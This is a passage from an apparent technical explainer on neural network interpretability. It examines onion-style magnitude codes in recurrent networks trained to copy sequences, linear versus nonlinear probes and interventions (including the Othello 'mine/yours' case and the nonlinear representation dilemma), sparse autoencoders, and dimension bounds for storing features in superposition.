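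For the networks trained with feedback, only the two probes that remove each token before reading the next one did well. This shows that the code is hard to read for a linear map and for the other decoders Csordás and colleagues tried. It does not support their stronger conclusion that an onion representation is impossible to decode without feedback, because the recurrent probe without feedback still recovered a quarter of the sequences at width 64 and 86 per cent at width 128, compared with 31 per cent for the linear probe at width 128. The onion probe also receives only the hidden state, so its output is a fixed function of that state, and a deep enough network could in principle compute that function in one pass.

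In the last row, the onion probe worked almost equally well on the networks trained without feedback, although the onion edit succeeded only 41 per cent of the time on them. The probe recognises each token with a two-layer network, which is flexible enough to read other kinds of code, so its success alone is weak evidence for an onion code. The edit is a stricter test because the original network has to continue correctly from the altered state.

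### The capacity argument

Csordás and colleagues explain the onion code as a way to use fewer directions. If every token in every position has its own direction, the network has to distinguish 30 × 9 = 270 directions in a 64-dimensional space. (They say 300, which would be right for ten positions, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) With an onion code, it only has to distinguish 30 directions, each at several sizes.

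This may explain why a narrow network would favour the onion code, but not why it would need it. The control networks of width 64 stored the same 270 combinations in a form that could mostly be read linearly. Garg and colleagues show that superposition makes this possible when few features are present at once, and here at most nine of the 270 are.

A linear code could fit in nine planes, or 18 dimensions, according to a short calculation that is not in the paper. We give each of the nine positions its own plane and place the 30 symbols at equal intervals around a circle in that plane. If we then read each position as we read the weekday in the earlier example, the correct symbol scores 1 and its neighbours, 12 degrees away, score 0.98, so choosing the highest score always gives the right answer.

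A difference of 0.02 leaves little room for error, and a trained network would do better to use more dimensions per position. It has about seven per position at width 64 and about five at width 48. It also needs some way to track its place and bring each token to the output layer in turn. Even so, the problem for a narrow network is the small margin for error and the difficulty of learning such an arrangement, rather than a strict shortage of dimensions.

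At width 64, networks without feedback had an accuracy of 1.00 and those with feedback 0.97, so training with feedback led to a slightly worse code even though a better one was available at the same size. Perhaps gradient descent finds the onion code more easily when feedback can remove tokens. The paper analyses only trained networks, so it can't show whether this happened.

The capacity argument is stronger at width 48. Networks with feedback scored 0.95 at that width, while those without it did poorly, which Csordás and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of separating so many directions in 48 dimensions. The onion code may have let networks of this size learn a task that they could not have learned otherwise.

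Networks with too few dimensions can also discard some features. In *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to output each input again after a fixed delay. Longer delays require more memory, because a network with d features and a delay of τ steps has to keep track of d(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age. According to a summary in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the networks kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps, and one with any longer delay. Much of that analysis concerned networks of width 2. A network on the copying task can't drop tokens without getting the sequence wrong, which helps to explain why the smallest networks compressed them with a nonlinear code.

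### Linear encoding with nonlinear decoding

The example with two symbols showed that the toy model's code is nonlinear only in its decoding. Csordás and colleagues use a similar formula to rebuild a hidden state of their trained networks from its tokens, adding up the scaled token vectors and a remainder.

Because the encoding is a sum, extra width could make the same kind of code linearly readable. The following derivation is not in the paper. Let x₁ and x₂ be the vectors for the first and second tokens, and suppose that the hidden state holds two copies of the sequence with different decays:

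H₁ = x₁ + 0.4 x₂

H₂ = x₁ + 0.2 x₂

Neither copy is linearly readable on its own. But subtracting one from the other removes the first token:

H₁ − H₂ = 0.2 x₂

The linear map 5(H₁ − H₂) gives the second token, and another, 2H₂ − H₁, gives the first. For the sequence "ab", with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the copies are H₁ = (1, 0.4) and H₂ = (1, 0.2). Their difference is (0, 0.2), and five times that is b. Each copy is still an ordinary onion code, but the state now has four entries instead of two, and a linear map can recover both tokens from it.

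The general condition comes from an older theory in cognitive science, which *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses to describe how networks store lists. Each element, or "filler", has a vector, and so does each position, or "role". The network represents a list as the sum of the products of each filler vector with its role vector, called a tensor product representation. A linear map can recover every filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

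In the example, a position's role vector lists its scale in each copy. The vectors are (1, 1) for the first position and (0.4, 0.2) for the second, and neither is a multiple of the other. With a single copy, they would be the numbers 1 and 0.4, which are multiples of each other. Nine positions would need at least nine copies, and nine copies with nine different decays would always be enough.

In practice the linear readout may be very sensitive to error. Suppose there are three tokens and three copies, with decays of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. To isolate the third token, a linear map has to add the copies with weights of 50, −100 and 50. An error of 0.01 in each copy could then produce an error of 2 in the answer, twice the size of a token's entry. If the decays are further apart, at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights fall to about 3, −6 and 3. A network that needs to be read linearly therefore benefits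 from making its copies as different as possible.

### Whether this describes the wider networks

At width 1,024, the gates close sharply and leave one token in each group of entries, so the network doesn't seem to hold many copies that fade at different rates. Its code is an extreme case of the same formula, with role vectors (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on. The linear probe and the position swap both succeed because these vectors are linearly independent and also perpendicular. Calling this an onion code with extra copies would be misleading, because the tokens no longer overlap.

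The results at width 256 with feedback fit the derivation better. There the linear probe scored 0.89, but swapping single positions worked only 18 per cent of the time. Role vectors that are independent but not perpendicular could produce both results. In the two-copy example, a change to the first token moves the two copies in the ratio 1 to 1, and a change to the second moves them 2 to 1, so the two directions are only 18 degrees apart. A linear map can still separate them, but distributed alignment search uses a rotation, so the subspaces it assigns to different positions are always perpendicular.

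At width 128 with feedback, the linear probe scored 0.31, the multilayer probe 0.55 and the onion probe 1.00. Much of the code was therefore still hard to read directly. These networks might hold several overlapping copies that are too similar for a linear map to separate reliably, or they might store pairs, as Csordás and colleagues suggest. Gate patterns might help decide between these explanations, but the paper shows them only for widths 64 and 1,024.

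The onion edit may also work on wide networks because its formula covers a range of codes. It gives each entry of the hidden state its own decay, so it isn't limited to a single onion. Csordás and colleagues suggest that all their networks start with open gates and close them in order, and that the edit can imitate this closely enough. Each entry's scale follows an exponential curve plus a straight line, which can't reproduce a sharp change exactly. For example, an entry that holds only the third token should have a scale of zero at every other position. But many entries with different decays may together approximate the right change.

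To support this explanation, they point to the narrow networks without feedback, where the edit did much worse. At width 64 it scored 0.41 without feedback and 0.87 with it. The gap shrank at width 128, to 0.76 against 0.89, and disappeared from width 256 upwards. At width 1,024 the edit scored slightly higher without feedback, 0.98 against 0.94. The edit's score therefore gives almost no information about which code the wide networks learned.

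### Other recurrent networks

Csordás and colleagues studied only one artificial task, in which the network recalls tokens in a fixed order, and one architecture, the GRU. They suspect that other gated recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, also benefit from onion representations. They think the same code could arise in transformers and in state space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, but they did not test either. They are also unsure whether the code would be useful in networks trained on more complex, realistic tasks.

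No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 paper's comparison across widths, with or without feedback. A September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists the onion representation under GRUs and cites that paper as its source. However, two extensions to other recurrent networks exist.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested directly whether such networks add tokens together. They trained six networks of width 256 on sequences of six tokens from an alphabet of 20. A GRU, an LSTM and a simple recurrent network without gates learned to copy the sequences, and another of each learned to reverse them. They then fitted a tensor product formula to each network's final encoder state and gave the decoder the formula's output instead of the real state. Each decoder produced the whole sequence correctly at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

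This is strong evidence for linear encoding, because the formula contributes a fixed vector for each combination of token and position, whatever the other tokens are. But it doesn't show which code the networks used. The formula has enough parameters to give every combination any vector, so it would fit an onion code and separate subspaces equally well.

Their linear probes, one for each position, are more informative on this point. The table gives the percentage of tokens the probes identified correctly.

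| Position in the input | GRU, copying | GRU, reversing | LSTM, copying | LSTM, reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 59 | 100 | 66 |
| 2 | 100 | 86 | 98 | 71 |
| 3 | 100 | 92 | 91 | 75 |
| 4 | 99 | 98 | 87 | 87 |
| 5 | 94 | 100 | 85 | 99 |
| 6 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 100 |

The first token is the easiest to read in the copying networks, and the last token is the easiest in the reversing networks, which output it first. With some exceptions, the later a token is output, the harder it is to read linearly. An onion code would produce this pattern, since the next token to output always makes the largest contribution. Zhang and McCoy cite the onion code as a structure their formula can capture, but they did not measure the size of each token's contribution, so the match is only suggestive.

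Six positions and 20 symbols make 120 combinations, and a hidden state of 256 numbers can give each one its own perpendicular direction, so lack of space can't be the reason here. The networks without gates had room for the same arrangement, and linear probes correctly identified at least 99.8 per cent of their tokens at every position. Gates may therefore matter as much as width, but this is a guess because there was only one network per condition. Some of the trained probes also missed information that a linear map could read. For the first token in the reversing LSTM, a linear probe derived from the fitted formula got 76 per cent right, ten points more than the trained probe, so the table understates what a linear map can read.

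The other extension is the LSTM of width 128 that repeats English words. Momeni and colleagues describe the onion and spiral codes as compressed tensor product representations. They edited the network's state with formulas that restricted the role vectors to different degrees. The edits succeeded 64 per cent of the time when all the role vectors had to be multiples of one vector, as in a strict onion code, 72 per cent when they could vary within a plane, and 78 per cent when they could vary in eight dimensions. The role vectors for different positions therefore differ in more than size, as they would with several different decays or with a rotation.

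This was also the smallest LSTM to repeat all its training words perfectly, so it was narrow for its task, yet it still did not use a strict onion code. But Momeni and colleagues studied only that size and did not vary the feedback. There appears to be no published test of the onion code in state space models or transformers.

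## What probes and interventions can and cannot detect

The evidence for a magnitude code in the narrowest networks is that linear tools failed on them and a nonlinear one succeeded. But a linear probe will also fail on a linear representation if the researcher trains it to find the wrong feature, and a flexible enough nonlinear method will find almost any structure in almost any network, even one with random weights.

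### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers and a hidden state of 512 numbers on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given only the list of squares played so far and had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent after. Memorised games can't explain this result, because the rate was still only 0.02 per cent when they chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data.

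Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. A probe with one extra nonlinear layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on the untrained copy. When the researchers altered the hidden state until this probe classified a disc as the other colour, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. They concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

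The study's conclusion depended on its choice of labels, even though it was careful and included an untrained control and an intervention. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network for whether discs belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly.

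| Probe | Earliest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62 | 75 |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63 | 99 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 91 | 99.6 |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical scores for "mine" and "yours", and finds that a linear probe works even on a single-layer version of the network.

Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses this representation. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's direction for "mine" to the hidden state at each layer. Without this edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.72 errors when judged against the altered board. Adding the direction cut this to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

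### How a sign flip hides a linear feature

Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, so the labels "mine" and "yours" are more useful to the network than colours. The colour that counts as "mine" changes every turn.

Take one occupied square. Let c be 1 if its disc is black and −1 if it is white, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then m = c × t is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose the hidden state holds m and t as two separate entries:

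| Disc | Turn | Hidden state (m, t) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | (1, 1) |
| White | Black | (−1, 1) |
| Black | White | (−1, −1) |
| White | White | (1, −1) |

A linear probe can read "mine" or "yours" from the first entry, but not the disc's colour. The two states with a black disc are at opposite corners of a square, and the two with a white disc are at the other corners, so no straight line separates black from white. To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply m by t, which requires a nonlinear layer. A linear probe trained only on black's turns could read the colour perfectly, because t would always be 1 and m would equal c.

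The scores fit this explanation. About 53 per cent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and picked the colour of the others at random would be right about 76 per cent of the time. Their linear probes scored 77 to 80 per cent, and the best in Nanda and colleagues' table scored 75 per cent, so neither could detect much about colour.

This network does represent colour nonlinearly, and Nanda and colleagues say their results do not contradict the earlier ones. They also note that it can be hard to tell which feature is the natural one. If a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance, we could call that a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared.

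### Whether relabelling could make the onion code linear

The onion code might be another case of the wrong labels. In the toy model with two symbols, the four possible states lie on a line in alphabetical order (aa, ab, ba, bb). Longer sequences also lie in alphabetical order, provided the decay is below 0.5. A linear map with a threshold can cut the line only once, so the only yes-or-no features it can read are whether the sequence comes before a certain point in the alphabetical list.

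These features do make the code linear. For two tokens there are three possible cuts, and knowing which side of each cut a sequence falls on identifies the sequence. But this replaces two tokens with three features, and nine tokens with 511, because the line for nine tokens has 512 points and each cut separates only one neighbouring pair. In Othello, by contrast, the new labels describe the board with the same 64 squares, plus whose turn it is. The alphabetical features also cannot be changed independently, since any sequence that comes before "ab" must also come before "ba".

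A better counterpart to "mine" is "the next token to output", which the network's output layer reads linearly at every step. But this feature covers only one token at a time, and the later tokens remain hard to read.

The network probably does not store tokens by their distance from the end of the sequence. If it did, a search for one subspace per position from the start would fail, because the third token would be in a different place in a sequence of five than in a sequence of nine. The onion edit also counts from the start and ignores length, so it would be very unlikely to succeed as often as it did, which was 87 per cent of the time at width 64. Csordás and colleagues tested another relabelling, into pairs of neighbouring tokens, on the narrowest networks, and it failed.

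None of this rules out a simple relabelling for the trained networks. But the search for one needs limits, because anyone who can redefine the features after a failed test can always claim that the representation is linear. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that a claim should specify the model, the location in it, the feature, the data and the acceptable error.

### Control tasks for probes

The opposite mistake is to attribute to the network something that the probe has learned from its own training. For example, if a probe trained to label words as nouns or verbs can recognise individual words from the hidden state, it can learn from its training examples that "cat" is a noun, whether or not the network represents nouns as a category.

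Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In a control task, the researcher gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains the same type of probe to predict it. The labels are arbitrary, so the probe has to learn them itself. They define a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

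If a probe scores 97 per cent on the real task and 92 per cent on the control, for example, its selectivity is only 5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe relies on task-relevant structure in the hidden state. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for labelling parts of speech were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy.

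Selectivity is only a rough guide. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task gives each word one fixed label, unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the task is therefore a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one, so the score depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe.

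A control can also test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states along a language model's chain of reasoning will lead to success. Success rates vary with position in the chain, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising position alone. One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. All 50 main probes did better than this control.

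### The nonlinear representation dilemma

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions have the same weakness as probes, although they look safer because the network itself has to produce the right output from the edited state. The paper examines what happens when any invertible function can replace the rotation in distributed alignment search.

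A small example, which is not in their paper, shows the problem. Suppose a network computes whether p and q are both true. Its hidden state is just (p, q), with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it outputs "true" if the two entries add up to more than 1.5. Someone claims that the network first checks whether p equals q, then outputs "true" if they are equal and p is true. This procedure always gives the right answer, but nothing in the network compares p with q.

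Now let the map be a lookup table that turns each hidden state into two new numbers, one for whether p equals q and one for p:

| Hidden state (p, q) | Mapped state (p equals q, p) | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | False |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | False |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | False |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | True |

If the base is (1, 0), the source is (0, 0), and we swap only the first mapped number, the base's mapped state changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Mapping back gives the hidden state (1, 1), and the network outputs "true", as the two-step procedure predicts. Every other swap works too, so the claim passes the test perfectly, even though the comparison of p with q takes place in the map.

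A rotation can't do this. For the same base and source, the edited entries add up to at most 1.21 however we choose the rotation and assign the rotated dimensions, so the network still outputs "false".

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
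- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition lets the map recover the input from the hidden state, and the third lets it produce a new state that gives the required answer. They prove that untrained transformers almost always meet the second condition, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but they argue that it seems to hold in practice.

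The proof doesn't establish whether training can find such a map, so the paper also includes experiments. In one, a network with three layers of only 16 neurons computed whether two pairs of inputs both matched or both differed. When the maps were rotations, swaps became much less accurate at the third layer, but this drop disappeared with flexible nonlinear maps. The most flexible map exceeded 80 per cent accuracy even when the network's weights were random.

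They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appeared. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. When the map was limited to a rotation, swaps in the largest model became nearly perfect only by the end of training, and their success rate roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

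A researcher who uses a linear map assumes that the network stores information linearly, while one who uses an unrestricted map can find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues offer no general remedy for this dilemma. They suggest using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They also recommend testing how well a map generalises. In the mango task, the nonlinear map did badly on test sentences with names that were not in its training data.

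### How much freedom the onion edit has

The onion edit is much more restricted than these maps. It has 2,176 learned parameters at width 64, but some are redundant. Adding the same vector to every token vector changes nothing, because the edit uses only their differences, and stretching the same entry in every token vector has no effect if the scales shrink to match. Removing this redundancy leaves 2,048 free parameters, almost the same as the rotation's 2,016. At width 1,024, the rotation has about 16 times as many free parameters as the edit.

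The edit has to replace any of the 30 tokens with any of the other 29 at each of nine positions, a total of 7,830 replacements. Each has to work whatever the other tokens are, and the researchers tested the edit on new sequences. The edit can't act as a lookup table for hidden states, as Sutter and colleagues' maps can, because the vector it adds doesn't depend on the rest of the sequence.

But the edit has an advantage over a subspace swap, because the researchers supply the identity of the token being replaced, while a swap uses only the two hidden states. The edit's success is therefore good evidence that tokens add together in the hidden state, but it is little evidence of how hard they are to read. The argument that they are hard to read still depends on the failure of linear tools, which could fail because the researchers tested for the wrong feature.

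Restricting the scale to a straight line cut the edit's accuracy to 21 per cent, probably because a line fits only some positions. In the toy model, the scales for the first four positions are 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. A straight line through the first two gives −0.2 and −0.8 for the third and fourth, and the negative sign means the edit would add the old token there and remove the new one. The line can still be right at two positions, which may be why accuracy stayed well above zero.

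This control removes the exponential part of the formula. Csordás and colleagues do not report the reverse control, which would remove the linear part instead. They also do not report an edit with a freely chosen scale at each position, which would show whether the decline must be exponential or just curved.

They also report no tests on untrained networks. The onion edit would almost certainly fail on one, since an untrained network doesn't reproduce the tokens that the edit leaves alone. The more useful test would be to train the probes on an untrained GRU. With small random weights, its update gates are all close to 0.5, so each step halves the old state and adds half of the new content. After three tokens the state is roughly

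0.125 u₁ + 0.25 u₂ + 0.5 u₃

Tokens differ in size by position before any training, and the newest is the largest. The copying networks need the first token to be the largest, so they must have learned to reverse this order. But a linear probe might also do badly on the untrained network, and unless we test this, we can't tell how much of the probe's failure at width 64 comes from what the network learned.

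### What sparse autoencoders miss

A standard sparse autoencoder trained on the toy model's four states could reconstruct them perfectly with two dictionary vectors, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The vector for "a" would have a score of 1.4 for "aa", 1 for "ab", 0.4 for "ba" and 0 for "bb". A researcher who looked at which inputs gave it a nonzero score would probably conclude that it means "the sequence contains an a". The researcher could easily miss that the sizes of the scores also encode the order of the tokens, and could not discover this from the reconstruction error, which would be zero.

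The encoder can also select the wrong dictionary vectors when they overlap, because it scores them all in one linear step. Suppose the dictionary contains a = (1, 0), c = (0.6, 0.8) and d = (0, 1), and the hidden state is (1, 0.1), made up of "a" at strength 1 and "d" at strength 0.1. If the encoder uses the dictionary vectors as its weights, the scores are 1 for "a", 0.68 for "c" and 0.1 for "d". An encoder that keeps the two highest scores chooses "a" and "c", although "c" is absent. Learning separate weights can reduce such errors, but the encoder is still a single linear map with a cut-off.

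Matching pursuit avoids this error by choosing one vector at a time. It picks "a", which has the highest score, and subtracts it, leaving (0, 0.1). The new scores are 0 for "a", 0.08 for "c" and 0.1 for "d", so it correctly picks "d" next. Costa and colleagues built a sparse autoencoder around this procedure. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) compared it with a one-step autoencoder on one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, allowing each to use up to 32 vectors per hidden state.

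Both autoencoders reproduced about 99.9 per cent of the variation in the hidden states. But when Vompa put the reconstructions back into the model, its prediction loss rose by 0.100 with the one-step encoder and by only 0.041 with matching pursuit. Matching pursuit uses about 16 times as much computation, but that does not seem to explain the difference, because another iterative encoder with the same amount of computation raised the loss by 0.132. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large feature strengths in the hidden states, which matching pursuit can remove before finding smaller ones. Vompa acknowledges that it is speculative whether the model itself stores features that only an iterative method can read.

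Matching pursuit resembles the way a narrow GRU reads its onion code, but it wouldn't fully decode it. For "ba", with the state (0.4, 1), it would correctly find "b" and then "a". For "bb", with the state (0, 1.4), it would subtract the whole 1.4 and miss the second "b". To separate repeated tokens, an encoder has to subtract a fixed amount for each position, as the onion probe does.

### Controls for a claim of nonlinearity

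When a linear tool fails, researchers need evidence that it would have found a linear code if one existed. The networks without feedback provide this evidence at width 64 but not at width 48. Researchers could fill this gap by building hidden states by hand, with five of the 48 numbers reserved for each of the nine positions, and testing whether distributed alignment search can find subspaces that small. As the Othello case shows, they should also test any other labels that the task makes plausible.

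A nonlinear tool's success is stronger evidence of a nonlinear representation if the tool has no more freedom than the linear tool it beats, does much worse without its nonlinear part, and fails on networks known to use a different code. The onion edit meets the first two conditions at width 64. It does not meet the third, because it reaches 94 per cent accuracy at width 1,024, where the networks are known to use a different code.

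Csordás and colleagues tested the edit on new sequences, but its training data included every token at every position. A stricter test of generalisation would leave some combinations out of the training data, such as one particular token in position 4, and then test the edit on those. An edit with a separate vector for each combination would have no vector for the omitted ones, but the onion formula predicts the missing vector from the same token at other positions.

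## Theory of storing many features in few dimensions

The copying experiment can't show whether other narrow networks should also learn nonlinear codes. To work that out, we need to know when a linear code can no longer store all the features. This depends on the width of the hidden state, how many features it may have to store, how many of them are active (nonzero) at the same time, and what the decoder is allowed to compute.

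### Two features in one number

The smallest example comes from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Dai Shi and colleagues. Two independent features f₁ and f₂ are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the hidden state is a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

The table shows what two decoders output for f₁ when p is 0.05. The first outputs h if h is positive and 0 otherwise. The second is the best linear map, 0.05 + 0.5h.

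| Features present | Probability | h | f₁ from the cut-off | f₁ from the linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Only the first | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Only the second | 4.75% | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The cut-off is wrong only when both features are present and cancel out, so its mean squared error is 0.0025. Always guessing the average has an error equal to the feature's variance, 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The cut-off therefore explains about 95 per cent of the variance (1 − 0.0025/0.0475). At p = 0.01 it explains 99 per cent.

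The linear map explains 50 per cent of the variance however rare the features are. Its output must change by the same amount when h moves from 0 to −1 as when h moves from 0 to 1. The estimate of f₁ should stay at 0 in the first case and rise to 1 in the second, so the best compromise is a slope of one half.

Storing both features in one number reduces the total error as long as the decoder can use the cut-off. A network that stored only f₁ and always output 0 for f₂ would have a total error of 0.05, ten times the 0.005 it gets by storing both.

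This nonlinearity is mild, though, because a linear map followed by a threshold at 0.5 detects f₁ just as well as the cut-off does, and the linear probes discussed earlier could use such a threshold. A magnitude code is harder to read. If h = f₁ + 0.4f₂, the four combinations give four different values, 0, 0.4, 1 and 1.4, so a nonlinear decoder makes no mistakes even if both features are usually present. But no single threshold can pick out f₂, just as none could pick out the second token in the earlier two-symbol example. The best linear map explains 86 per cent of the variance of f₁ and only 14 per cent of the variance of f₂. The magnitude code is also more fragile, because an error of 0.2 in h can cause a mistake, compared with 0.5 for f₁ − f₂.

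### Linear and nonlinear superposition

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder explains nearly all of each feature's variance, up to a tolerance fixed in advance. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear map can reach that tolerance, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can.

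With a tolerance of 10 per cent and p = 0.05, the two features in f₁ − f₂ are in nonlinear superposition. The tokens in the toy onion code are too, because a token's vectors at different positions are parallel and overlap completely. A network that avoids a magnitude code may therefore still use linear superposition.

Linear superposition is impossible when the features are all independent and outnumber the dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that if the features have equal variance, a linear readout of N dimensions can explain at most N features' worth of variance in total. The two codes above both reach this limit for one dimension, since the shares of variance they explain (50 + 50 and 86 + 14) each add up to 100 per cent.

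Correlated features can exceed the limit. If a third feature always equals the sum of two others, two dimensions can hold all three, and a linear map can read each of them exactly. Features of real text are correlated more loosely. For example, a passage that mentions Christmas is more likely to mention December. Overlap between the directions for these two features then helps the decoder, because evidence for one word is evidence for the other.

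Prieto and colleagues tested how this affects what a network learns. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct 12 features, using a decoder with a cut-off at zero. The features were correlated in a ring, so each occurred most often with its neighbours. At widths below 6, the networks arranged the features in a circle and used linear superposition. From width 6 to 10, they switched to opposite pairs like f₁ − f₂, which need the cut-off. At width 12, every feature had its own perpendicular direction. So the narrowest networks in this experiment used the linear code, the reverse of the pattern in the copying task.

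Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours linear superposition. The squared weights add up to about M if the network stores each of M features at full strength, but only to N if it uses a linear code that keeps just the N main patterns of variation.

Prieto and colleagues then trained similar networks on sets of words from Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. In a network of width 1,000, a linear map explained 98 per cent of the variance for the names of the months, although no two months had perpendicular directions. In a network of width 800, they counted 522 words in linear superposition, which were the most frequent words, and 4,073 in nonlinear superposition. The criterion was loose, since a decoder had to explain only half of a word's variance, but both kinds of superposition clearly occurred in the same network.

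### Guarantees for every combination of features

Width alone puts only a weak limit on how much information a hidden state can hold. If a decoder can distinguish L values of each entry, N entries have Lᴺ distinguishable states. The signs of 48 numbers alone have 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, combinations, which is more than the roughly 20 trillion nine-token sequences in the copying task. The smallest GRUs could in principle have given each sequence its own pattern of signs, but the hard part is learning a code that the network can also decode.

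Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions that takes if the encoding is linear. Let there be M possible features, of which at most k are active at once, each with a strength between −1 and 1. For a nonlinear decoder, they take the answer from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that recovers signals from few measurements. A number of dimensions proportional to

k log(M/k)

is enough to recover every combination exactly. The decoder considers all the sets of feature strengths that could have produced the hidden state and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

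They proved two new bounds for a linear decoder, where M is the number of possible features and k is the number of active ones. If no feature's value may be off by more than ε, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log M is enough, and at least a constant multiple of (k²/log k) × log(M/k) is necessary. The required number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with M for both linear and nonlinear decoders, but it grows roughly as k for a nonlinear decoder and k² for a linear one.

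Garg and colleagues show that k² log M dimensions are enough by giving each feature a random vector of length 1 and using the same vector to read it. With enough dimensions, no two vectors overlap by more than ε/k, so k active features together disturb a readout by at most k × ε/k = ε.

To show that a linear decoder can't do much better, they consider a grid of M rows and M columns that records how strongly each readout responds to each feature:

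1. The diagonal of the grid must be close to 1, because each readout has to respond to its own feature. The other entries are interference.
2. Everything passes through N numbers, so the grid has rank at most N. A grid of low rank cannot have ones along its diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere.
3. The same holds for any large enough group of features. If N is too small, it follows that some readout responds by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features.
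4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. Activating those k features together disturbs the readout by more than ε.

Applying a cut-off or threshold after the linear map doesn't change this growth. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for yes-or-no features classified by a threshold. The trick for f₁ − f₂ fails whenever both features are active, so it doesn't remove the k² in general. To do better, a decoder has to consider the features jointly, for example by identifying one, subtracting it and reading the next, as the narrow GRUs do with their tokens.

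### Guarantees for most combinations

A network can often perform well even if it fails on rare combinations of features. In September 2026, Vompa showed that allowing such failures reduces the number of dimensions required for linear decoding from about k² log M to k log M. The features again have random directions, but the readout now only has to succeed with high probability on one fixed set of active features.

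Fewer dimensions are needed because the features' effects partly cancel. When directions are random, some active features raise a readout and others lower it, so their total effect grows roughly as the square root of k, the number of active features. The stricter guarantee has to hold for every set of active features, including those in which all the effects go the same way. With a million features and ten active at once, there are more than 10⁵³ possible sets.

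Both proofs contain explicit constants, so we can calculate how large N has to be for each to apply. Garg and colleagues' argument works if N is at least 4k² ln M / ε². If there is no other noise, Vompa's works if N is at least 2k ln(2M/δ) / ε², where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The table uses ε = 0.5, which is enough to classify yes-or-no features, and δ = 0.01.

| Possible features | Active at once | Dimensions that suffice for every set | Dimensions that suffice for a given set, 99% of the time |
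|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 9 | 7,300 | 780 |
| 1 million | 10 | 22,100 | 1,530 |
| 1 million | 20 | 88,400 | 3,060 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 33,200 | 2,080 |

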